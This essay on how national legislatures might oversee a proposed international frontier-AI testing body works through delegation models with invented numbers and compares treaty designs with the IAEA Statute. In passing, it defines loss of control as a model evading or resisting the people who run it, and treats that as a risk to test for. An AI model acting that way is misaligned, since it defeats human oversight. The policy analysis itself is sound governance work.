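# Legislative oversight of an international AI body: shaping its priorities in advance or reviewing its work afterwards

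## International AI bodies and the two ways legislatures can oversee them

Legislative oversight is how an elected assembly directs and checks the people who exercise public power in its name. Most of it concerns a country's own government. When governments hand tasks to international organisations, national parliaments have less control. A parliament can question its own minister, but it usually cannot summon the organisation's staff, and where states decide jointly, its minister is only one of many participants. In late 2026, governments are discussing an international institution for frontier AI, the most capable models, built by a small number of companies (the frontier developers). The institution would set standards, enable checks on whether developers meet them, and convene states when models become dangerous enough. Legislatures could try to influence what it works on before it starts,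 review its work afterwards, or do both.

An international AI body is an organisation of several states that sets standards for advanced AI, tests it or verifies developers' claims about it. As of December 2026, no treaty body has the power to test frontier models. The closest equivalent is a regional body, the European Commission, which can evaluate general-purpose models on the European Union's market under the EU's AI Act. At the global level, there is a network of national institutes, a scientific panel and a diplomatic forum.

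### The bodies that exist

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, as the UK's AI Security Institute recounts in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, linked the new name to a stronger focus on the science of testing. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

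NAAIMES compares methods and publishes guidance, and it has no authority over developers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document it issued in July, covers tests that software runs and scores, and includes a section on defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting tests to match. The member institutes are still part of their own governments and bring national aims to the network. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests as well as for good measurement.

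The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence but does no testing. It released a preliminary report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In a later thematic brief on an incident involving AI agents, the panel treated a possible loss of human control as a matter of collective security (Outlook India, *'Need Greater Inclusion'*).

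The Global Dialogue is a meeting with no standing power to set rules. Representatives of 170 countries attended alongside companies and civil society groups. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) wrote that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work separately, and that the UN panel's evidence has no formal channel into the Dialogue's negotiations. They want the UN to create one before the next round in May 2027. They also want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, which neither UN body can require.

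### The call of 21 September 2026

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, make three requests in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Finally, they ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

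A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which agreed duties or consultations begin. For example, a threshold might be the point at which a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The world leaders' call for global oversight doesn't set one. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the call also isn't binding and doesn't create a UN agency or a compulsory testing regime; governments would have to negotiate all of that. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the call.

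The phrase "enable verification" could mean that an institution runs its own laboratory, accredits outside evaluators, or checks results submitted by national institutes. What a legislature could try to influence differs in each case. A laboratory has a testing budget and a queue of models to test, while an accrediting body has mainly its standards and its list of approved evaluators.

At launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom,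 France, Japan and India had not signed. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so an institution made up only of the signatories would depend heavily on those companies' consent for access to their models.

The signatories are all heads of state or government or foreign ministers, except for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. The text addresses companies, governments, regional organisations and UN member states, but gives parliaments no role. It does not specify who would tell a government's delegate what to ask of the new institution, or to whom the institution would answer. If states founded it by treaty, many constitutions would involve legislatures in ratification, but by then the negotiators would have settled the wording.

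### The Paris text and the British G20 presidency

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron chaired a meeting that produced a second text. The French presidency published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The two versions differ by one word. The French version lists verification, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management, among the fields that urgently need tangible results, and the Canadian version omits it. The difference could matter because verification is the function that would most clearly set a new institution apart from the existing network.

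The first signatories were six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four people from civil society organisations (including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for LawZero). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository. They also recognised that NAAIMES could help make methods and results comparable across countries. National authorities still oversee compliance. Developers are to meet the safety standards that these authorities set or recognise, with independent outside evaluation.

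The remaining commitments, reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) by the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, include early warnings of serious incidents, confidential channels for whistleblowers, ways to shut a model down, and clearer liability for large-scale damage. The signatories will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which is roughly as far as the September call went.

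The British and Japanese governments and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries was among the first signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that China, Google and Meta were also missing, and that nobody had yet explained how the commitments would be enforced. Libnanews (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, believes states may reasonably monitor models in different ways. That view fits a network of national institutes better than a single verifying body.

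The next large occasion is the United Kingdom's G20 presidency in 2027. In the press release *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), the British government promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and to advance work on international standards. Stanciuc reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency. The G20 matters because the United States, China, India and Japan all belong to it.

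On 2 December, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney was still seeking coordination through the G7, the G20 and smaller coalitions, according to ABC Color's *Carney pide coordinación internacional ante los ciberataques con herramientas de IA* (2026). Days earlier, Canadian authorities had disclosed a theft of government data by intruders who had apparently used AI tools. Carney acknowledged that the US administration takes a different position, and he thought the next six months would be essential for finding out whether the main AI powers can agree on safety measures.

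### Evaluation priorities

Whatever form a testing body takes, it will not have the capacity to test everything. Its evaluation priorities are its decisions about which risks, models and capabilities to test first, and how much money and staff to give each.

Suppose that a body employs ten testers, which gives it 120 tester-months a year, and that developers release twelve frontier models in that year. A proper test of one model takes 5 tester-months for help with cyberattacks, 10 for biological misuse, 8 for loss of control (the model evading or resisting the people who run it) and 4 for discrimination (worse treatment of some groups of people). These figures are invented, but the arithmetic would look similar with real ones. Testing one model for all four risks takes 27 tester-months. Testing all twelve takes 324, and the body has 120. Here are three plans it could afford, with the number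 of models it would test for each risk:

| Plan | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Discrimination | Tester-months used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four risks, few models | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 108 |
| The two cheapest tests, all models | 12 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 118 |
| Biological misuse only, all models | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

If the body tests four models for everything, the other eight will reach the public without being tested by it. Running the two cheapest tests on every model would produce many results but no information about loss of control. The plan devoted to biology makes sense only to someone who thinks biological danger is far worse than the others.

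Specialists can greatly improve this choice because they know which tests measure something real, how fast a given ability is growing, and where a national institute has already done the work. But the choice also depends on how to weigh a small chance of mass death against harm that many people experience every week, and test results can't settle that. Governments and publics disagree about it; S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, has urged countries of the Global South to ensure that their concerns do not lose priority, Outlook India reported.

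The Paris signatories have already chosen some priorities. Their common framework is to focus particularly on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on the risks of autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. That list does not include discrimination. The UN panel's preliminary report had a different emphasis, at least as summarized by Hickok and colleagues, who highlight human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Neither list came from a legislature, and some of the companies that agreed to the Paris list build the models that evaluators would test.

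### Oversight before and after the decision

In most international organisations, a governing board of delegates from the member governments adopts the budget and a work programme, which sets the planned activities and resources for one or more years. A permanent staff, the secretariat, carries out the programme. Political scientists describe each step as a relation between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out with some discretion (choices the agent may make without asking). A legislature is several steps removed from the secretariat. It deals with its own government, whose delegate has one seat on the board, and the board directs the secretariat.

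Ex ante oversight is legislative influence on a decision before it is made. A legislature can exert it through the body's founding mandate, instructions to the delegate, consultation, or conditions on funding. In the example, a parliamentary committee might tell the minister in the autumn to support only a work programme that tests at least six models for loss of control. Those tests would take 48 of the 120 tester-months, so the board would have to cut other testing.

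Ex post oversight is legislative review of what a body has already done, with possible consequences. Here the committee waits for the annual report, sees a zero in the column for loss of control, calls the minister in to explain, and perhaps cuts the country's next contribution. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), part of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, similarly defines ex post scrutiny in *Parliamentary Oversight of the Executive in the OSCE Region* (2025) as parliament's reactive checks on events that have already taken place.

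Whether a step counts as oversight in advance or review afterwards depends on the decision in question. A hearing in March 2028 about the tests of 2027 reviews the 2027 programme afterwards, but if the board adopts its 2029 programme that summer, the same hearing may shape that programme in advance. Similarly, a budget cut after a bad year both penalises past conduct and limits what the body can plan next. The two forms of oversight differ most when a decision is hard to reverse. If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies, even if a later review finds that the body should have tested the model first.

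Accountability is a narrower idea than oversight. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Writers who follow Bovens divide this process into information, debate and consequences. A body that only posts its annual report online has supplied information. If a committee then questions the minister or the body's director about the report, that adds debate. The committee also needs a way to impose consequences for a bad answer, such as a vote on funds or on the minister's future. An instruction given in advance is a form of control, but it does not create accountability in this sense by itself, because there is no conduct to explain yet. It does give the forum a standard for judging the body's work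 later. For example, a committee that asked for six tests and got none can ask why.

Legislatures often leave their formal powers to impose consequences unused. ODIHR, which compared the rules of 56 states, observes that a parliamentary majority tends to protect the government it supports, so it judges a parliament's capacity for oversight mainly by the opposition's rights. Its study covers national executives. Overseeing an international body is harder because a minister can truthfully tell the committee that other governments outvoted the country's delegate.

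In AI policy, the terms ex ante and ex post are also commonly used for the regulation of products. Ex ante regulation sets conditions that a developer must meet before releasing a model, such as the mandatory testing in the September call. Ex post regulation applies after harm has occurred and includes liability for large-scale damage, which the Paris signatories promised to clarify. Both kinds of regulation apply to companies, whereas legislative oversight of an international AI body applies to the institution that does the regulating or testing. Either kind of oversight can therefore be combined with either kind of regulation. For example, a parliament that reads an annual report on pre-release tests is carrying out ex post oversight of ex ante regulation.

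## When it pays to instruct in advance and when to review later

A voter who wants an international AI body to test more models for loss of control has to go through parliament, the government and the body's governing board to instruct its secretariat. The economist Roland Vaubel used this chain of delegation to explain why international organisations can drift away from what voters want. At each link, those receiving instructions have their own aims and know things that those giving them do not, and the losses compound. If, for illustration, each of the four links passed on 80% of what voters wanted, only about 41% would reach the secretariat (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Real links fail in different ways, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

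### Losses along the chain

The link between voters and parliament is weak, since few people choose a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI testing, and finding out what legislators have done takes time. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) points out that informed voters benefit everyone else, so each voter is tempted to leave the work to others. It also discusses the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold's more hopeful argument that activists and election challengers search voting records, and that legislators who fear exposure will respect the wishes even of people who pay no attention.

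Clinton and Tessin (2008) looked for this effect in American politics and found little evidence of it. Strong challengers were no more likely to run against unresponsive incumbents, and outside groups did not publicise highly unresponsive votes in campaign advertising. One of the votes they studied, on granting China permanent normal trade relations with the United States, was far better known than an AI body's testing programme is likely to be.

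At the next link, parliament lacks information about its own government, whose officials negotiate in meetings that legislators do not attend. The governing majority may also prefer not to act on what parliament knows.

On the governing board, a delegate's voting power limits what parliament's instructions can achieve. If 20 states decide by simple majority, a delegate who follows the instructions exactly supplies one of the 11 votes needed. If the board decides by consensus, the delegate can block a bad programme but can't force the others to adopt a better one.

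The board has trouble overseeing the secretariat mainly because the secretariat has more expertise. The testers know how reliable a test is and how long it really takes, while delegates mostly see what the testers report. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, call this hidden knowledge and quote the sociologist Max Weber's view that bureaucracies try to increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. An independent audit can provide better information about the secretariat, which a parliamentary instruction cannot, but of the two, only the instruction can tighten control over the minister.

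### Why more overseers can mean less oversight

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows that twenty parliaments may watch a body less closely than one would, even if they all want the same thing from it. In his model, two legislative principals oversee an agency that carries out a project for them. They see the project's total cost, but only the agency knows how much of it was avoidable. Each principal can pay for an audit that may uncover this, and both learn whatever the audit finds.

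Suppose an audit costs 4 and is worth 3 to each of two principals. Together they would gain 6, but neither will pay 4 to gain 3, so there is no audit. Better audits can make this problem worse. If an audit succeeds half the time, a second, independent audit raises the chance of discovery from 50% to 75%. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the second raises the chance only from 90% to 99%, so each principal has more reason to leave the audit to the other.

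In Gailmard's model, legislators do not always do too little oversight, because some of its rewards, such as publicity for exposing waste, go only to the legislator who does the work. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) likewise describe committee chairs using oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents. Legislators seeking publicity would probably give plenty of attention to an AI body that had missed a spectacular danger. They would get much less publicity for correcting a badly designed test before it caused any trouble, although this might do more good.

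### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished "police-patrol" from "fire-alarm" oversight, terms political scientists still use. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for problems themselves, for instance by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In fire-alarm oversight, they wait for affected groups to complain, then respond. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress could control agencies without much patrolling, because aggrieved groups would complain and the prospect of complaints would keep officials in line. Patrols take time, and a legislature that checked everything would lose the benefit of delegating the work.

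Alarms take the legislature little effort, but the people who raise them may lie or exaggerate. Lupia and McCubbins model a single decision to find out when a legislature can still learn from such people. An agency has proposed replacing an existing policy, and the legislature does not know whether the new policy would be closer to its wishes. An informed outsider claims that the proposal is better or worse. With some probability, a verifier then reveals the truth, and an outsider who lied is penalized. The legislature can also spend resources on its own investigation before it accepts or rejects the proposal.

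Four conditions help the legislature learn from an outsider's alarm: a penalty for lying, a visible action that requires a sacrifice from someone, an outsider with goals similar to the legislature's, and a chance of verification. Apart from a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but if all four are absent, the legislature learns nothing from the alarm. If patrols also take too many resources, delegation amounts to abdication, and the result depends entirely on whether the agency happens to share the legislature's goals.

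Suppose policies are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outsider loses 0.2 if the verifier exposes a lie, which happens half the time. The expected penalty for lying is then 0.1. The outsider can't gain more from a lie than the distance between the proposed and existing policies, so it has no reason to lie about a proposal within 0.1 of the existing policy. If it reports that a proposal is worse, the legislature can therefore rule out a slight improvement, but not a large improvement that the outsider would hate. Modest penalties thus make reports on small changes trustworthy first. A developer whose next release is worth billions would need to face a very large penalty, or almost certain exposure, before a committee could simply believe its complaint about a test.

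If the secretariat must go through a long and expensive procedure to change its testing programme, legislators can infer that any change it proposes is fairly large, but they still won't know whether it is a good one.

People who raise alarms seldom want the same things as the legislature. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994), a comment on the model, observes that they are usually the winners and losers from a regulation, with more extreme views than either the legislature or the agency. However, legislators generally know where such groups stand and can allow for it. A committee can expect a developer to want fewer tests and a safety campaign to want more, but it is less likely to know what the current tests achieve.

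Opposing groups can check each other's claims, since each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Legislators can also create their own agency to verify claims, as the US Congress did with the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). Both methods need evidence that can be checked, and for AI tests, the developer and the body itself may hold much of it.

Some errors also raise no alarm. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that grant benefits, where clients complain about wrongful refusals but not about wrongful grants. AI testing has a similar imbalance, because developers notice when a test delays a release, but outsiders can't tell when a test the body never ran would have found a danger. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) examines how lopsided outside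 information leads to lopsided political control. Legislators who relied on alarms alone would probably hear far more about excessive testing than about neglected risks, until something went wrong. Whistleblowers could correct some of this, but only for dangers that an insider already suspects.

Legislators must then decide whether to act on an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) note that scholars know much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about how individual legislators decide whether to intervene, although the procedures sometimes depend on those interventions. Intervening takes more work when the agency is an international body, because a legislator must persuade the committee, the minister and then other governments. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the legislature can still reject the proposal after hearing the alarm. A national parliament has a comparable chance only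 if the alarm comes before the board votes, or if the board is willing to reopen its programme.

### A model of the choice

The delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström posed in the 1970s, is a standard way for economists to weigh an agent's expertise against a principal's control. In it, a principal who can't pay an expert agent to act as the principal wants decides which choices to allow. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran later used related models to study how much freedom Congress gives to agencies. The example below follows this tradition and uses invented numbers.

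Let θ (theta) be the level of testing effort on one risk that is best from the legislature's point of view. For loss of control, 0 could mean testing none of a year's twelve new models, 0.5 testing six and 1 testing all twelve. When the legislature gives its instructions, nobody knows θ, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The body's staff observe θ later, but they want to exceed it by b, perhaps because they find this risk especially interesting or care too little about the other tests it displaces. They can go above 1 by testing some models twice. The legislature's loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and θ, so doubling the gap makes the loss four times as large. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, attribute these basic assumptions to Holmström.

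If the legislature fixes the level in advance, its best choice is 0.5. Its average loss, measured as the squared distance between the level and θ, is then 1/12, or about 0.083, whatever the staff want. If it lets the staff choose, they pick θ + b, so the loss is always b².

The legislature could instead set a ceiling. The staff then choose θ + b or the ceiling, whichever is lower. According to Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2023), the best ceiling for an agent who is already informed equals the average right level in the cases where it binds. Here the best ceiling is 1 − b, since it binds when θ is between 1 − 2b and 1, and those values average 1 − b. In these cases, which make up a share 2b of the total, the average loss falls from b² to b²/3, so the overall loss is b² − 4b³/3.

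With later review, the staff first choose the level themselves. After a share d of the period has passed, a review finds the bias with probability p. If it does, the legislature gets the level corrected for the remaining time. The expected loss is b²[1 − p(1 − d)], compared with b² without review. If p is 0.7 and the review comes three months into a one-year programme, so that d is 0.25, it removes 0.7 × 0.75, or 52.5%, of the expected loss.

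| Arrangement | Legislature's expected loss | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level fixed in advance at 0.5 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Free hand | b² | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Ceiling at 1 − b | b² − 4b³/3 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Review after a quarter of the period | b²[1 − 0.7 × 0.75] | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| Review after all the harm (d = 1) | b² | 0.040 | 0.160 |

When b is 0.2, fixing the level is the worst choice and early review is the best. The staff want somewhat too much testing, but they still adjust it in response to what they learn, whereas fixing the level a year earlier prevents any adjustment. A ceiling helps only if it is loose enough. At 0.8 it reduces the loss to 0.029, but at 0.6 the loss is 0.040, the same as with no ceiling.

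When b is 0.4, the legislature's loss is almost twice as large with a free hand as with a fixed level, and the ceiling and early review perform nearly equally. In general, the ceiling does better than review when b is greater than three quarters of p(1 − d), which is about 0.39 here. As the disagreement grows, the ceiling binds more often and prevents a larger share of the loss. When b reaches 0.5, the ceiling binds in every case, and the legislature no longer gains anything from the staff's discretion.

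The legislature can also combine the two. If a successful review lets it correct the level in either direction, even above the ceiling, the expected loss is 0.014 when b is 0.2 and 0.035 when b is 0.4.

Suppose that all the harm occurs before the review, so that d = 1. Review then gains nothing, even if it is certain to find the bias, because it comes too late to correct anything. The ceiling still saves as much as before. With b at 0.4, even the crude fixed level is better than review. A model whose weights are already public comes close to this case.

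Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much harm the correction can still prevent. When b is 0.2, review does better than the ceiling if less than about 62% of the harm happens before the correction. When b is 0.4, the limit is about 24%. If harm is concentrated at the start, d should measure the share of harm done rather than the share of time passed, because a review held a month after release can be too late for a danger that arises on the first day.

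If the staff want to do too little testing, the same calculations apply in reverse. The legislature then needs a floor, and the best one is b. A committee instruction to its minister to insist on tests of at least six models would set a floor of 0.5. If the staff wanted only 0.2 less than the right level, that floor would produce a loss of 0.056, compared with 0.040 with no floor. The best floor would be 0.2, between two and three models. A minimum that seems prudent can therefore be worse than having none if the staff are only slightly biased and the right level might be low.

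These results also depend on how much is unknown. If everyone knew that θ lay between 0.25 and 0.75, a level fixed at 0.5 would lose only 0.021, compared with 0.040 if the body chose freely with b at 0.2. Early review would do only slightly better than the fixed level. Laussel and Long (2019) reach a related conclusion about constitutional limits on politicians. They find that voters should allow a wider range of choices when the state of the world is more uncertain. Legislators can therefore be more specific about familiar risks than about new ones.

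A different kind of rule may work for capability thresholds. Suppose the right answer is either a full test (1) or no test (0), depending on whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the legislature allows only those two options, staff with b below 0.5 will always choose correctly. With b at 0.4, staff who see that no test is needed would prefer 0.4, but they choose 0 because it is closer than 1. Anesi and Seidmann study cases with a limited number of possible situations and find that the best rule typically excludes some intermediate choices as well as high ones. In the two-option example, a clear trigger lets the legislature use the staff's knowledge without giving staff much room to follow their own preferences, but someone must first put the threshold in the right place.

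### What the model omits

This model leaves out the burden of review, but real reviews require money, experts and access to results that may be secret. With b at 0.2, early review beats the ceiling by only 0.010, so the ceiling would do better if that burden exceeded 0.010 in the same units. If many parliaments stand to benefit, each may also wait for another to take on the burden, as in Gailmard's model.

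The staff in the model also don't expect anyone to punish them. Suppose instead that they face a penalty of x² if a review discovers that they have exceeded the right level by x, and that departing from their own preferred level gives them a loss of (x − b)². With a 70% chance of discovery, they minimise (x − b)² + 0.7x², so they choose an excess of b/1.7, or about 59% of b. The legislature's loss falls to 0.014 when b is 0.2 and to 0.055 when b is 0.4. It falls from the first day, so the prospect of a review can help even when the review comes too late to correct anything.

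This only works if the threat is credible. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein concludes that congressional oversight significantly affects how American agencies behave. Cameron and Rosendorff (1993), in *A signaling theory of congressional oversight*, treat hearings as signals of how likely a committee is to make the effort to pass a bill that overrules an agency. A national committee cannot threaten an international secretariat with such a bill.

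Cameron and Gordon discuss a further difficulty in the context of elections. A voter who looks only to the future has no reason to punish an incumbent if the replacement would be worse. A parliament may face the same problem when considering whether to cut its contribution to the only body that tests for a particular danger. The cut would punish past neglect by reducing future testing, so the staff might reasonably expect parliament to back down. Threatening the career of a minister or director avoids this problem if a good successor is available.

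The model also assumes that the staff acquire their knowledge without effort. Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to find out the right decision. Tight limits then have another drawback, because an agent with little influence over the decision has little reason to investigate. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule sets a ceiling and also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would make without investigating. For a testing body, a board might rule out a middling amount of testing, so that the staff have to find out whether a risk deserves a lot of testing or very little. Ball and Gao also find that, for some levels of effort needed to investigate, a principal does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because the principal gives up less by using a rule that penalises ignorance.

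Legislators may not know the size of b, either. In *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, Tanner (2018) shows that a single ceiling for every type of agent can still be the best rule if the principal's utility is concave enough, which roughly means that large errors are disproportionately bad. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find that letting the agent choose freely within a range is the best rule if the two sides' preferences are close enough. Laussel and Long recommend both a floor and a ceiling when voters know neither the state of the world nor a politician's preferred policy.

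Disagreement among the principals is a harder problem for an international body. Suppose that the staff want θ + 0.2, one parliament wants θ, and another wants θ + 0.4. Each parliament loses 0.040 if the staff choose freely. The first would like a ceiling of 0.8 and the second a floor of 0.6, but each limit would make the other parliament worse off. If the board needs consensus, it adopts neither limit, and the staff continue to choose freely even though both parliaments consider them biased. The parliaments might still agree to commission an audit, since both lack information about what the staff are doing, but they would probably ask for opposite corrections after reading it.

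## Setting the body's task in its founding agreement

Parliaments that want opposite things from a testing body have the most leverage before it exists, because a state that dislikes the founding treaty can refuse to join. Legislators can press their views while governments negotiate the treaty, then vote on whether to accept it and write the national laws that put it into effect. They may vote again if members amend it.

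### Negotiation, consent and national law

In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and they can attach conditions. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons can repeatedly postpone ratification by voting against it, but can't rewrite the text.

The European Parliament must consent to the EU's trade agreements, and it has used that final vote to gain influence earlier in the process, as the legal scholar Weiß describes in *The Role of the European Parliament in the Implementation of Trade Agreements*. The European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, has agreed to keep Parliament informed until the negotiators initial a text. It must also explain what it did with Parliament's comments. Those comments matter because Parliament can refuse consent, as it has done several times. But refusing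 after years of talks damages the EU's credibility with other countries, so a legislature that waits until the vote to state its conditions may find it hard to insist on them.

National law can then hold up a treaty for a long time. At a hearing in the British Parliament in February (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026), Sir Desmond Swayne MP pointed out that the United Kingdom had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI 18 months earlier, and that no signatory, including the United Kingdom, had ratified it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw no significant obstacle but said that putting the convention into effect took extensive work. He also said it was still an open question whether Britain would extend the obligations to all private companies.

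A treaty on AI testing would raise similar questions. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter a developer's premises and examine its models, and the developer would want legal protection for its secrets. A legislature that had no say over the treaty's wording could still shape these rules for its own territory, as long as they met the treaty's requirements.

An international body's first work programme may be well advanced by the time legislatures consider its founding treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material, began this way. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, report that 82 states took part in the conference on its founding Statute and that 70 signed on 26 October 1956. An annex to the Statute established a commission of 18 states on the day signing opened, and its tasks included recommending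 a programme and budget for the agency's first year. The Statute took effect only on 29 July 1957, after enough states had ratified it. Diplomats could therefore prepare the first programme while legislatures were still considering whether their countries should join. A parliament that cares which AI risks a new body tests first should ask to see the draft programme together with the treaty.

### Two founding texts compared

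The IAEA's Statute gives the agency two aims: to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. The Statute doesn't divide the budget between them. It requires the agency to use its resources efficiently and for the greatest possible general benefit, with attention to the needs of poorer regions, a standard that would justify almost any work programme. A legislature that approved this wording therefore hadn't decided how much the agency should spend on helping to build reactors and how much on inspectors.

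The Statute is much more exact about procedure. The ten members most advanced in nuclear technology have seats on the governing board, alongside members chosen by region. Most board decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds. Inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need, but only for projects that the agency supports or that states have asked it to inspect. Staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency, including national parliaments.

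For frontier AI, the comparison has to be with a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop the most advanced AI development. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers AI far more capable than humans an extinction risk. Their proposal goes well beyond what the leaders asked for in September 2026, but it is a useful comparison because it includes thresholds and rules for changing them.

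States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise a technical body.

| | IAEA Statute | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Promote atomic energy and keep the agency's help out of military use | Prevent artificial superintelligence |
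| Fixed in the text | Inspectors' rights, make-up of the board, voting rules | Computing limits, inspection duties, voting rules |
| Left to later decisions | Programme, budget, further materials to control | Budget, test methods, new computing limits, boundaries of banned research |
| Amendment | Two thirds of members voting, then acceptance by two thirds of all members | Consensus of the Executive Council |
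| General review | If members vote for one; first vote at the fifth annual session | Every three years |
| Expiry date | None | None |
| Role of legislatures | None named; ratification and amendment follow each state's "constitutional processes" | None named; no article on ratification; states must pass any laws needed to punish banned research |

The amendment rules differ most in how much say they give legislatures. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute binds every member once two thirds have accepted it, even a member whose parliament rejected it, but that member can then withdraw. Under the draft AI treaty, the council could amend the obligations of a state without a council seat, and neither that state's parliament nor its government would get a vote. To leave, the state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

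A treaty of this kind can have a more open amendment procedure. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XIV*, another version of the institute's draft, published to accompany a book, allows any member state to propose amendments. In the version by Scher and colleagues, states outside the council may only recommend them, and the council can ignore the recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can react faster and that requiring it to reach consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

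### Thresholds that go out of date

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They therefore use the amount of computing as a proxy. This proxy weakens over time because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite.

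Suppose that negotiators choose 10²⁴ FLOP because of what a model trained at that scale could do on the day they sign. After nine months, the time the IAEA's Statute took to come into force, a developer could match that model with less than half the computing. After two years, it would need a ninth. After about 4.2 years, it would need a hundredth, or 10²² FLOP, and could train the model without asking anyone. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient. The institution that governments are discussing would probably have no such ban.

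Ordinary treaty amendment is far too slow to keep up with technology. The 1989 edition of the IAEA's *Statute* records three amendments in 32 years, the first of which concerned seats on the board. The agency has kept up partly through an open definition. The Statute lists plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium as special fissionable material, and lets the board add other fissionable material by simple majority, without any parliament's approval.

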